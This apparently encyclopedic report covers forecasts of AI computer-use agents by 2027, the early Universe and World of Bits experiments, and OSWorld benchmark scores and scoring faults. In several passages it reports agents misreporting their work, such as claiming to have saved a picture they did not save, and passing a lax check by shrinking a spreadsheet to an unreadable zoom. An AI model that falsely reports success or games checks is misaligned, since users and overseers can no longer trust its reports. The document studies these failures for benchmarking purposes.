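# Forecasts of autonomous computer use by 2027 and their track record

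## What is being forecast, and how such forecasts are made

Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and forecasting groups have published predictions of when AI systems will operate computers on their own, many of them for 2027 or shortly before. Some forecasters expected AI to handle routine office software, while others expected something closer to a remote employee, able to complete assignments that take days. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with events up to December 2026, but the comparison depends on exactly what each forecaster predicted and how they arrived at a date.

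### What a computer-use agent does

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and acting through mouse, keyboard, code or other tools. A neural network, called the model, selects each action. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools and runs its loop of observing and acting. Many such agents work through the graphical interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus a person clicks, rather than through typed commands.

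Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting the company's Claude models control a desktop, uses the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The current version has 17, including left click, drag, scroll, type and screenshot. The model requests a screenshot, and the scaffold captures the display and returns the image. The model locates the browser in the image, sends a click at a pair of pixel coordinates, and requests another screenshot to check whether the browser opened. It then clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and requests another screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model sends a reply that contains no action, which the scaffold treats as the end of the task. One complete attempt, from the first action to the last, is called a rollout.

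The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) writes each step of the agent's loop as a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t). Here g is the user's goal, o_t is what the screen shows at step t, and m_t is what the agent has kept in memory. The model's policy, π, assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, and a_t is the action drawn from them. Because of this random draw, the same agent can take different routes through the same task on different runs.

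An agent can easily skip checking the result of an action. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step. Otherwise, an agent can click "Save", move on without entering a file name in the dialogue box, and report that it saved a picture when it did not.

An agent with the right tools can also skip the browser and fetch the picture with a typed command. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats screen-based and command-line agents as two forms of one loop that differ in their feedback. A command returns text and an exit code, a number that shows whether the command worked, while a click returns another screenshot, which the model has to interpret. This difference matters whenever a forecaster applies a trend from programming to work on a screen.

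### Four milestones

Forecasters often use a single phrase, such as "AI that can use a computer", for several different milestones. An agent may pass a benchmark, finish long tasks unaided, be reliable enough to work unsupervised, or be in wide use, and a date forecast for one of these does not apply to the others.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The best-known one for computer use, OSWorld, consists of everyday tasks in real desktop software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (January 2025) reported a score of 38.1% for the company's new agent, compared with 72.4% for people.

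Long tasks, unlike short ones, require an agent to keep track of its work for hours and recover from its own mistakes without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress here by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. A 12-hour horizon at 50% therefore means even odds on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace jobs connect to other jobs and other people, and the goal may shift along the way.

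A forecast can easily be right about a benchmark and wrong about reliability. Suppose that in January 2025 someone had seen OpenAI's 38.1% on OSWorld and predicted that by spring 2026 agents would outscore people on the benchmark, so that a user could leave them to do such tasks unsupervised. The first part of that prediction came true. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) noted in April 2026 that some agents had passed the human baseline. But when they ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries and only about 36% on all ten. So a user could safely have delegated roughly a third of the tasks. The agent never solved about a fifth in ten tries, and its results on the remaining two-fifths varied from one attempt to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6,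 the best performer in their main comparisons, succeeded on 70% of single attempts and solved 61% of tasks on all three tries.

Some of that shortfall comes from the test's instructions. When the researchers rewrote them to spell out what the grader would accept, the GPT-5 agent's share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. Removing the randomness from the model's choices helped two of three smaller models and made the third worse. Results on individual tasks can also change while the average stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, one agent scored 52.5% in each of two runs, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

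*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of research and file-handling tasks and on simulated customer service. The researchers measured whether a model behaved the same way on each run, whether it coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. Neither test involves clicking through a desktop, so the results are only indirect evidence about computer use. The researchers also point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be fine for an assistant whose work a person reviews but unacceptable for a system that runs unattended, and this applies to computer use too.

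Wide use depends on prices, law and the habits of firms as well as on ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between a capability's first appearance, its deployment in everyday products and its measurable effects on society. The gaps between these milestones vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into productivity gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The milestones also don't arrive in a fixed order. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants came into wide use while they were still unreliable, because programmers check the output.

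### How forecasters arrive at a date

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to future dates. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. A doubling time of six months gives a factor of 16 in two years, and a doubling time of four months gives a factor of 64, so a modest error in the fitted rate becomes a large error in the forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on a common scale and extrapolates the trend. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units and bring the score to about 4.4 by October 2028. That score corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper cautions that the calculation leaves out whatever drives the trend.

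Extrapolation mainly assumes that whatever produced past growth will go on producing it. It also needs a measure that keeps its meaning. A test loses its meaning when it saturates, that is, when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse. It can lose its meaning before then if developers train towards the test. Past data may also not settle which curve to draw. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential with a model in which growth eventually levels off. The two give similar projections until about July 2026, after which the exponential keeps climbing and the other flattens. Early evidence favours continued growth. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that capabilities were still improving rapidly, though the improvement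 was harder to measure.

Other forecasters project the inputs to AI, mainly the computation used for training (compute), and then assume a relation between those inputs and ability. *AI in 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, extrapolates the growth of training compute, which has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years of fourfold growth would multiply compute by 4^5, or about 1,000 (three orders of magnitude). Many forecasters also count effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A technique that halves the computation needed for a given result counts as a doubling of effective compute.

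Such models are attractive because their inputs depend on budgets, chip factories and power stations, so forecasters can check whether the money and electricity for the next step exist. Their weak point is the link from compute to ability. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training compute with estimates of the computation in a human brain, and estimated a median date of about 2050 for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. Sarma and colleagues report that later analysts put newer data into models of this kind and got dates around 2030, and that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the date by decades. Improvements in algorithms are also hard to model, because they may come suddenly and companies may keep them secret.

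A judgmental forecast is a prediction that a person makes by weighing evidence, without a fixed formula. It may come from one expert, a survey, or a crowd on a forecasting site. People can take account of developments that have no trend data yet, such as a new training method with promising first results, but this helps only if they know how much weight to give them. Survey answers are also very sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. In a similar survey one year earlier, the median for the first question was 2060. The respondents know the technology, but they have no track record on questions of this kind. The companies that invest most heavily also tend to announce the earliest dates, and it is hard to tell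 how far their investment is independent evidence for the forecast and how far it just reflects the same belief.

Judgment comes into the other two methods as well, since somebody has to choose the curve, the starting date and the measure.

### When the training method changes

A training paradigm is the main method by which a generation of models gains its abilities. Until late 2024 that method was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of existing text and images, piece by piece. Each wrong guess slightly changes the network's internal numbers, and over an enormous number of guesses the model learns grammar, facts and much practical know-how.

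Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on examples. An automatic check rewards correct results, and training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. For the cat errand, the check might be a short program that looks for a new image file on the desktop. Developers can run thousands of attempts this way without a person watching. *SCALECUA* (2026) applies the method to an agent that sees only screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard, using software to generate both the tasks and their checks. The method works only as well as the check. A program can confirm that the file exists, and perhaps that it shows a cat, but it cannot easily determine whether an email was tactful or a research plan worth pursuing.

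The central problem for every forecast of computer use is that a trend measured under one training paradigm may speed up, slow down or break under the next. A speed-up came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over its likely predecessor to reinforcement learning on reasoning, without a large increase in training compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the speed-up.

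Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models gained 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so a forecast that extended the non-reasoning trend would have put the best model at 142 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 that month, roughly 20 points higher. Part of the gap came from a single jump when reasoning models appeared, and the rest came from faster gains afterwards, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of the four measures it examined.

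A slowdown is possible for much the same reason. If reinforcement learning gave a large boost that developers cannot repeat, growth will fall back once they have used it up. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that the forecast depends entirely on whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is coming, which forecasters cannot determine by fitting a curve to past data.

The trend can also fail to hold from one kind of task to another. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although a change would have been hard to detect with about a year of earlier data. METR's November 2026 update provides similar evidence. Models asked to design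 new tests of AI did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Only some computer use is easy to check automatically. A program can check that an agent saved a file or submitted a form, and developers can train on millions of such cases. It can check much less of a morning of actual office work, where requests are half-stated and a colleague has to approve the result.

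## The first attempts to train computer-using agents, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, researchers were already training agents by trial and error to use a screen, keyboard and mouse, several years before language models were good enough to build on. That December, OpenAI released Universe, a platform that connected an AI agent to ordinary programs through a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels of the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI's computer-using agent of January 2025 had the same kind of interface, so the interface does little to explain the eight-year gap between the two.

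### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) described the laboratory's goal as a single agent that could use experience from many programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. OpenAI considered that a major step towards general intelligence. "The domain we chose is everything that a human can do with a computer," Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, told Wired. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) listed modest, nearer-term uses: filling out online forms, responding to emails and updating spreadsheets.

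Nobody at OpenAI gave a date for any of this, and the announcement conceded that solving Universe would take an agent far beyond the techniques of the time. OpenAI predicted how progress would come, and its model was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which the error rate of image-recognition programs had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI argued that similar progress on Universe would give researchers systems with broad intelligence. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that the new battleground was environments and computation "rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016).

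OpenAI also recognized a weakness in existing agents, which started with no knowledge and, in the announcement's words, would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until some action happened to earn a reward. It proposed training agents on many different games and websites so that they would build up knowledge of the world and reuse it on the next task.

### What the agents managed

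OpenAI's Universe launched with about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games. Only a few hundred gave the agent any reward, according to the project's code page. For many games, a neural network read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent. Web pages have no score, so researchers had to write a separate check for each task.

The first attempts used very small tasks. Mini World of Bits, or MiniWoB, was a set of 80 miniature web pages, each with one instruction and an automatic check that the agent had followed it. The easiest task was to click a particular button, and one of the harder ones was to reply to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI also began work on more realistic tasks, such as searching for a flight on a recorded copy of a real booking site.

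Training worked fairly well on games. An agent learned the table-tennis game Pong in an hour and reached a score of +17 out of 21, while people playing the same very fast version scored no higher than −11. Training also worked on several racing games. On some browser tasks, though, reinforcement learning failed because the agent did not reach a reward, so OpenAI had it copy recorded human demonstrations instead.

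*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) describes the browser work more fully. Its agents, trained with a combination of reinforcement learning and imitation, did well on tasks that needed only a click or two. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compiled scores from this and later studies, estimating some of them from graphs. In that compilation, the 2017 agents scored 1 out of 1 at dismissing a dialogue box, 0.62 at clicking a named button, and zero at logging in, picking a date from a calendar and booking a flight. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* (2025) quotes Shi and colleagues' conclusion that a large gap remained between agents and people.

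OpenAI soon abandoned Universe. Its code page now directs visitors to Retro, a library of video games, and OpenAI last changed *universe-starter-agent* (2016), the platform's sample agent, in April 2018. One engineering problem was that programs in Universe ran in real time without waiting for the agent, and another was that the delay between action and response varied. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later called the system unwieldy and said the models did not generalise, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. The failure to generalise was more serious, because generalising was the platform's purpose.

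### Why random clicking earns no reward

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the network by an amount proportional to R × ∇log π, where R is the reward and ∇log π is the direction of change that would make the actions just taken more likely. If R is zero, the network doesn't change. Training can penalize failed attempts instead, but if every attempt fails in the same way, the penalties don't show which actions were worth repeating.

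If a task takes ten steps, only one sequence of actions works, and an agent picks at random from ten possible actions at each step, its chance of success is (1/10)^10, or one in ten billion. Over 50 million attempts, the agent has about a 1 in 200 chance of earning even one reward. Universe's designers aimed to run 20 environments at once at 60 frames a second. Even if the agent acted on every frame in all 20 environments, it would take more than two and a half years, on average, to succeed once.

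A screen offers far more than ten choices. Humphreys and colleagues divided theirs into a 51 by 51 grid, which gives 2,601 cursor positions. If a button covers 26 of those, a random click hits it about one time in a hundred, and the chance of ten correct clicks in a row is about one in 10^20. Actual tasks are easier, because there is often more than one route and a person or agent can undo a wrong click, but each additional step still multiplies the odds against success. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) described the same problem in booking flights and answering emails, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence and learning stagnates.

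Pong is easier to learn than a long task because one side scores every few seconds, so even a bad player soon gets some feedback. ImageNet was easier still, because every photograph came with the right answer and a network could learn something from each one. The fall in ImageNet's error rate was therefore a poor guide to progress on Universe, where most attempts at a long task taught the agent nothing.

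A little prior knowledge greatly improves the odds. If the agent in the ten-step example chooses correctly half the time at each step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 50 million attempts give it nearly 50,000 rewards to learn from. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of its attempts.

These numbers also matter for forecasting. As the agent's accuracy at each step rises from 10% to 50%, its score on the full task rises only from almost zero to 0.1%, so a plot of benchmark results would look flat. Another 40-point rise in accuracy, to 90%, brings the score to 35%.

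### What demonstrations added

After 2017, researchers looked for ways to help agents reach their first rewards. Liu and colleagues used human demonstrations to limit which actions the agent could try at each step, in effect cutting the ten choices in the example to two or three. Their agent logged in almost perfectly but scored zero on booking a flight.

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the 2017 method, imitation plus reinforcement learning with a mouse and keyboard, but used far more human data. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours of demonstrations, while the DeepMind team paid 77 people to record about 6,300 hours. These recordings contained more than 2.4 million demonstrations and covered all 104 tasks in MiniWoB++, an enlarged version of the benchmark. The team trained one agent on all the tasks at once, giving equal weight to imitation and reinforcement learning,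 and its average score matched that of people.

| Task | People | Shi and colleagues, 2017 | Humphreys and colleagues, imitation only | Humphreys and colleagues, imitation and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pick a date | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Copy and paste | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

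Agents trained by imitation alone did very badly on the longer tasks, as did agents trained by rewards alone on many of them. Combining the two methods worked, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, because copying people makes an occasional success possible and reinforcement learning can then build on it. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the agent did no better than with none, but its performance kept improving as more were added, up to the full set. Humphreys and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so small differences between scores mean little.

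The agent relied heavily on the page's underlying code, which lists every button and text box by name, and its performance dropped by 75% when the researchers removed its access to that code. Most desktop software doesn't provide such a tidy list. The environment also supplied the phrases the agent needed to type, although the agent could manage without them by dragging text from the instructions into the form. It scored zero on a task that involved finding and deleting a file by typed command, and the researchers could not explain why.

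Extending the method to office work would also have required a lot of data. The training data included roughly 60 hours of recordings per task, for tasks that took people less than ten seconds on average. Training on all the tasks together was more efficient than training on each separately, so each new task might have needed fewer demonstrations than the last, but office work involves thousands of programs and tasks that last for hours.

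### Was pretraining the missing ingredient?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the World of Bits project at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the work was "way too early", so early that his team should not have been doing it. He argued that an agent that hits keys at random in search of a reward finds too few rewards, and will use vast amounts of computing without getting anywhere. It first needs the representations that a network acquires by pretraining on text, which is why today's computer-use agents are built on top of a language model. In the same interview, he predicted that making agents work properly would take about a decade. Schulman similarly called Universe a correct idea that came perhaps ten years too soon.

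The people who built OpenAI's later agents agree. The computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, which was released in July 2025, had the internal codename "World of Bits 2", The Decoder reported. Isa Fulford, one of the agent's developers, explained that a model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning can begin. Once the model had that ability, the old method of reinforcement learning worked. Her colleague Edward Sun said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the team trained the agent with the same technique as the reasoning model o1, rewarding it for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently.

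These are insiders' recollections, though, and some of the earlier results don't fit them. Humphreys and colleagues reached human level on MiniWoB++ without a pretrained language model. Their network learned its small vocabulary from scratch, and they concluded that earlier studies had mainly lacked enough human data. Gur and colleagues used neither a pretrained language model nor human demonstrations. In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018), they used software to generate smaller, easier versions of each task for the agent to practise on first. The agent then succeeded every time on several difficult tasks, including the flight booking that Shi's and Liu's agents had failed to complete. However, it acted directly on the elements of the page and didn't have to find them with a mouse.

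More computing power is another possible explanation. Casey Chu, also on the ChatGPT agent team, guessed that the scale of training had grown by something like 100,000 times since World of Bits. Pretraining and computing power increased together, so we can't separate their effects from the history alone. The ten-step example suggests that more computing power would not have been enough by itself. If each step offers ten choices, 100,000 times as many random attempts let an agent find sequences only five steps longer. If each step offers a hundred choices, the sequences are only two or three steps longer.

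Karpathy's lesson therefore holds for general computer use but not for small, fixed tasks. Demonstrations or a careful series of easier exercises could teach an agent to handle 104 miniature web pages, but neither prepared it for a program it had never seen. Pretraining on millions of manuals, help pages and forum posts gives a model rough information about what a "Save as" box is for before it ever uses a computer. None of these studies compared otherwise identical agents with and without pretraining, so the size of pretraining's effect is uncertain.

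A forecaster who relied only on agent scores would have gone wrong in both 2017 and 2022. In 2017, agents scored zero on logging in and booking a flight, and there was no sign in those scores that they would ever manage either task. In February 2022, the human-level average on MiniWoB++ suggested that the way forward was to record more people clicking. The useful evidence came from research on language models. Humphreys and colleagues themselves pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to WebGPT, a 2021 system in which a language model searched the web and followed links through a text-only browser. Someone who followed that work could have guessed that the next agents would be built on language models, but would still have had no trend from which to estimate a date.

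## OSWorld: how computer use is measured and how fast scores rose

In April 2024, a group led from the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software instead of the miniature web pages used earlier. Its scores gave forecasters a trend to extend. The best score rose from 12% at first to over 85% by the summer of 2026, although the tasks changed during that time. How much that rise reveals about office work depends on what the tasks require and how a program checks that an agent has completed them.

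### How OSWorld scores a task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks in web browsers, office programs, image editors and other common software. Testers often leave out eight that need Google Drive and use the other 361. Each task starts in a virtual machine, a computer simulated on another computer. A set-up file places documents on it and opens the right programs. The agent then receives an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and works until it reports that it has finished or it reaches the step limit.

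A script written for that task then examines the machine, for example by comparing the saved presentation with a correct copy or reading a browser setting. Only the final state counts, so an agent can complete the task in any way but gets no credit for partial completion. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark task by task and found that about 8% of the tasks ask for something the software can't do, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score about 8%.

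The best of the first models tested on OSWorld completed 12.24% of the tasks. Most failures came from clicking in the wrong place or from a lack of knowledge about how the software worked. College students completed 72.36% of the same tasks, taking a median of two minutes per task.

### Leading scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores on the original version of OSWorld rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to the 38.1% that OpenAI reported in January 2025. By then the test was deteriorating. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes about 300 faults that AI companies and others had reported. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and one had removed the data export that a task required. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected correct work. About ten people spent two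 months on repairs, and the group released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

Scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the new version, in which OpenAI's agent scored 31.3% at best, although different settings may explain part of the drop. The results distinguish plain models, which have no separate channel for writing code, from agents with more elaborate scaffolds. These scaffolds may combine several models, and most let the agent run code as well as click.

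| Leading score by | Plain model | Elaborate scaffold, one attempt per task |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4: 43.9% | CoACT-1: 60.8% |
| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | GTA1 with GPT-5: 63.4% |
| End of December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5: 67.1% |
| End of March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 72.1% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5: 74.5% |
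| End of May 2026 | Holo3: 80.4% | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7: 83.6% |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent: 90.2% |

The best scaffold was 17 points ahead of the best plain model in August 2025 and 4 points ahead a year later. By then, the models could do most of what the extra software had done for them.

When agents overtook people depends on which kind of agent counts. Simular, a company that builds computer-use agents, passed the human baseline in December 2025 with a score of 72.6%, using a scaffold that made ten attempts at each task and picked one. A closely related version scored 66.0% with a single attempt. A single-attempt scaffold first passed the baseline in February 2026, and models without a scaffold first passed it in April. Students set the baseline used in all these comparisons on the unrepaired tasks.

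The number of steps an agent may take also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Most entries come from a single run, and two runs of Holo3 had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a lead of a point or two means little. Developers seem to report their own scores honestly enough. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 was 85.0% in a comparison that R&D World (2026) published in June, and the official run in August gave 86.0%.

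### What the tasks ask for

Most OSWorld tasks are short. In an analysis that Epoch AI cites, the median task needed six actions, such as clicks or text entries. One six-action task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and about 5% need more than 50. One task that needs 104 actions is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

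Many tasks also need little clicking. An agent can complete about 15% of them using only a terminal, the window for typed commands. For another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, a model told to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it can edit the file with a few lines of code instead of working through the spreadsheet as a person would. OSWorld gives full marks for either method. Even the plain models in the table may have scored partly this way, because Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its scaffold had no tool for running code. A model that had improved only at programming would therefore have risen in the OSWorld rankings, and a forecaster could have mistaken this for progress in using a screen.

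OSWorld instructions can be harder to interpret than to carry out. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide where several boxes form a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could reasonably be expected to work out the intended answer. They judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate they considered normal for AI benchmarks. Some checks were too strict, such as one for a car-hire task that required a noon pick-up that wasn't in the instruction. Others were too lax, and an agent asked to zoom out "a little bit" could pass by shrinking a spreadsheet to an unreadable 10%.

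The test keeps changing, which is the most serious problem for anyone fitting a trend. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 repair had altered most of the instructions and that the maintainers had changed a further 10% since then. XLANG Lab, however, says it mainly corrected the scripts and reworded tasks only when it had to. Either way, repairing a task that no agent could pass raises scores even if the agents haven't improved.

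### When the score is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recorded failures were genuine. In July 2026 the researchers took 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified, and had two AI models judge each one from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly scored (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two-thirds of those cases, the agent had completed the task but the scoring script rejected the result, and in the rest the task itself was broken.

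On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases, the script rejected a correct solution. In another, the agent had to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. If the same share of all failures were correct solutions, an agent with a recorded score of 60% would have solved almost 66% of the tasks. But the researchers examined only failures, and the zoom example shows that agents can also pass when they shouldn't, so the audit doesn't show whether OSWorld scores are too low overall.

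Faulty tasks cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 5% of tasks are impossible to pass, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50% and half of the failures of one that scores 90%. This is why OSWorld is now close to saturation even though the best plain model is 14 points short of 100%. Nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is in practice, and a small difference between two agents near it may depend on which of them guessed what a faulty script would accept.

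*OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) tries to get more information from the old tasks by dividing more than 300 of them into over 2,800 subgoals and using AI judges to check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% for progress through the subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which grades the final state. Because the scoring methods differ, the gap doesn't measure a loss of ability. Subgoals are more useful for diagnosis, since they can distinguish an agent that clicks badly from one that types the wrong thing.

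### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the original.

One workflow is an expense claim. The agent reads the company's instructions, finds the receipts in an email account, matches them with charges on a bank website, and copies the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. One piece of evidence doesn't fit, and the agent should ask the user about it before sending the form. To make such tasks repeatable, the designers built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, and a simulated user who answers questions.

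Scripts check the result at an average of 27 checkpoints per workflow, and AI judges contribute about 12% of the total score. Each agent gets a full completion score, which is the share of workflows in which it passes every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some weighted more than others. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have a partial score of 90% but complete only about 6% of its workflows. In practice, successes and failures cluster, so the gap is smaller.

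The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it averaged about 43% of the credit on the workflows it didn't finish. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about a third of the cost. Completion rates fell steeply as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

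Clicking had been the main difficulty in 2024, but it no longer was. The designers found that agents forgot requirements stated at the start, overlooked messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and correcting mistakes. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading something else, and the agent kept following the old rule. Dong, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern on the older benchmarks, where poor planning and checking caused more of the genuine failures than clicking in the wrong place did.

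Some failures did come from operating the screen. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked, a problem people handle without thinking. Agents also avoided the visible interface when they could, by reading a program's hidden data or editing files directly. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and similar routes. OSWorld 2.0 is therefore partly a test of programming, although it was designed to test operating a screen.

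### Scores since June 2026

Developers reported much higher scores within months, but they used different task versions, graders and subsets. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, warns that mixing them is the main mistake to avoid. The table lists results that have both measures.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's designers, June tasks |
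| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August tasks with further changes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August tasks with further changes |

The highest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic used the designers' August tasks with their later corrections, and added its own fixes to the set-up and grading, which it had reported to the designers. It states that the results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's partial score, for example, rose from 66.1% in Anthropic's previous figures to 72.9% under the new conditions. Fable 5.1 may be slightly better than its score, because it received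 a zero whenever its safety filters interrupted a task.

Part of the apparent doubling of full completion in ten weeks, from 20.6% to 41.7%, comes from a change in the test. In a more cautious comparison, Snorkel AI, which helped write the benchmark, ran Claude Opus 5 with the same step limit and kind of tools the designers had used for Opus 4.8, and got 31.4%. An improvement of about eleven points in a summer is still fast.

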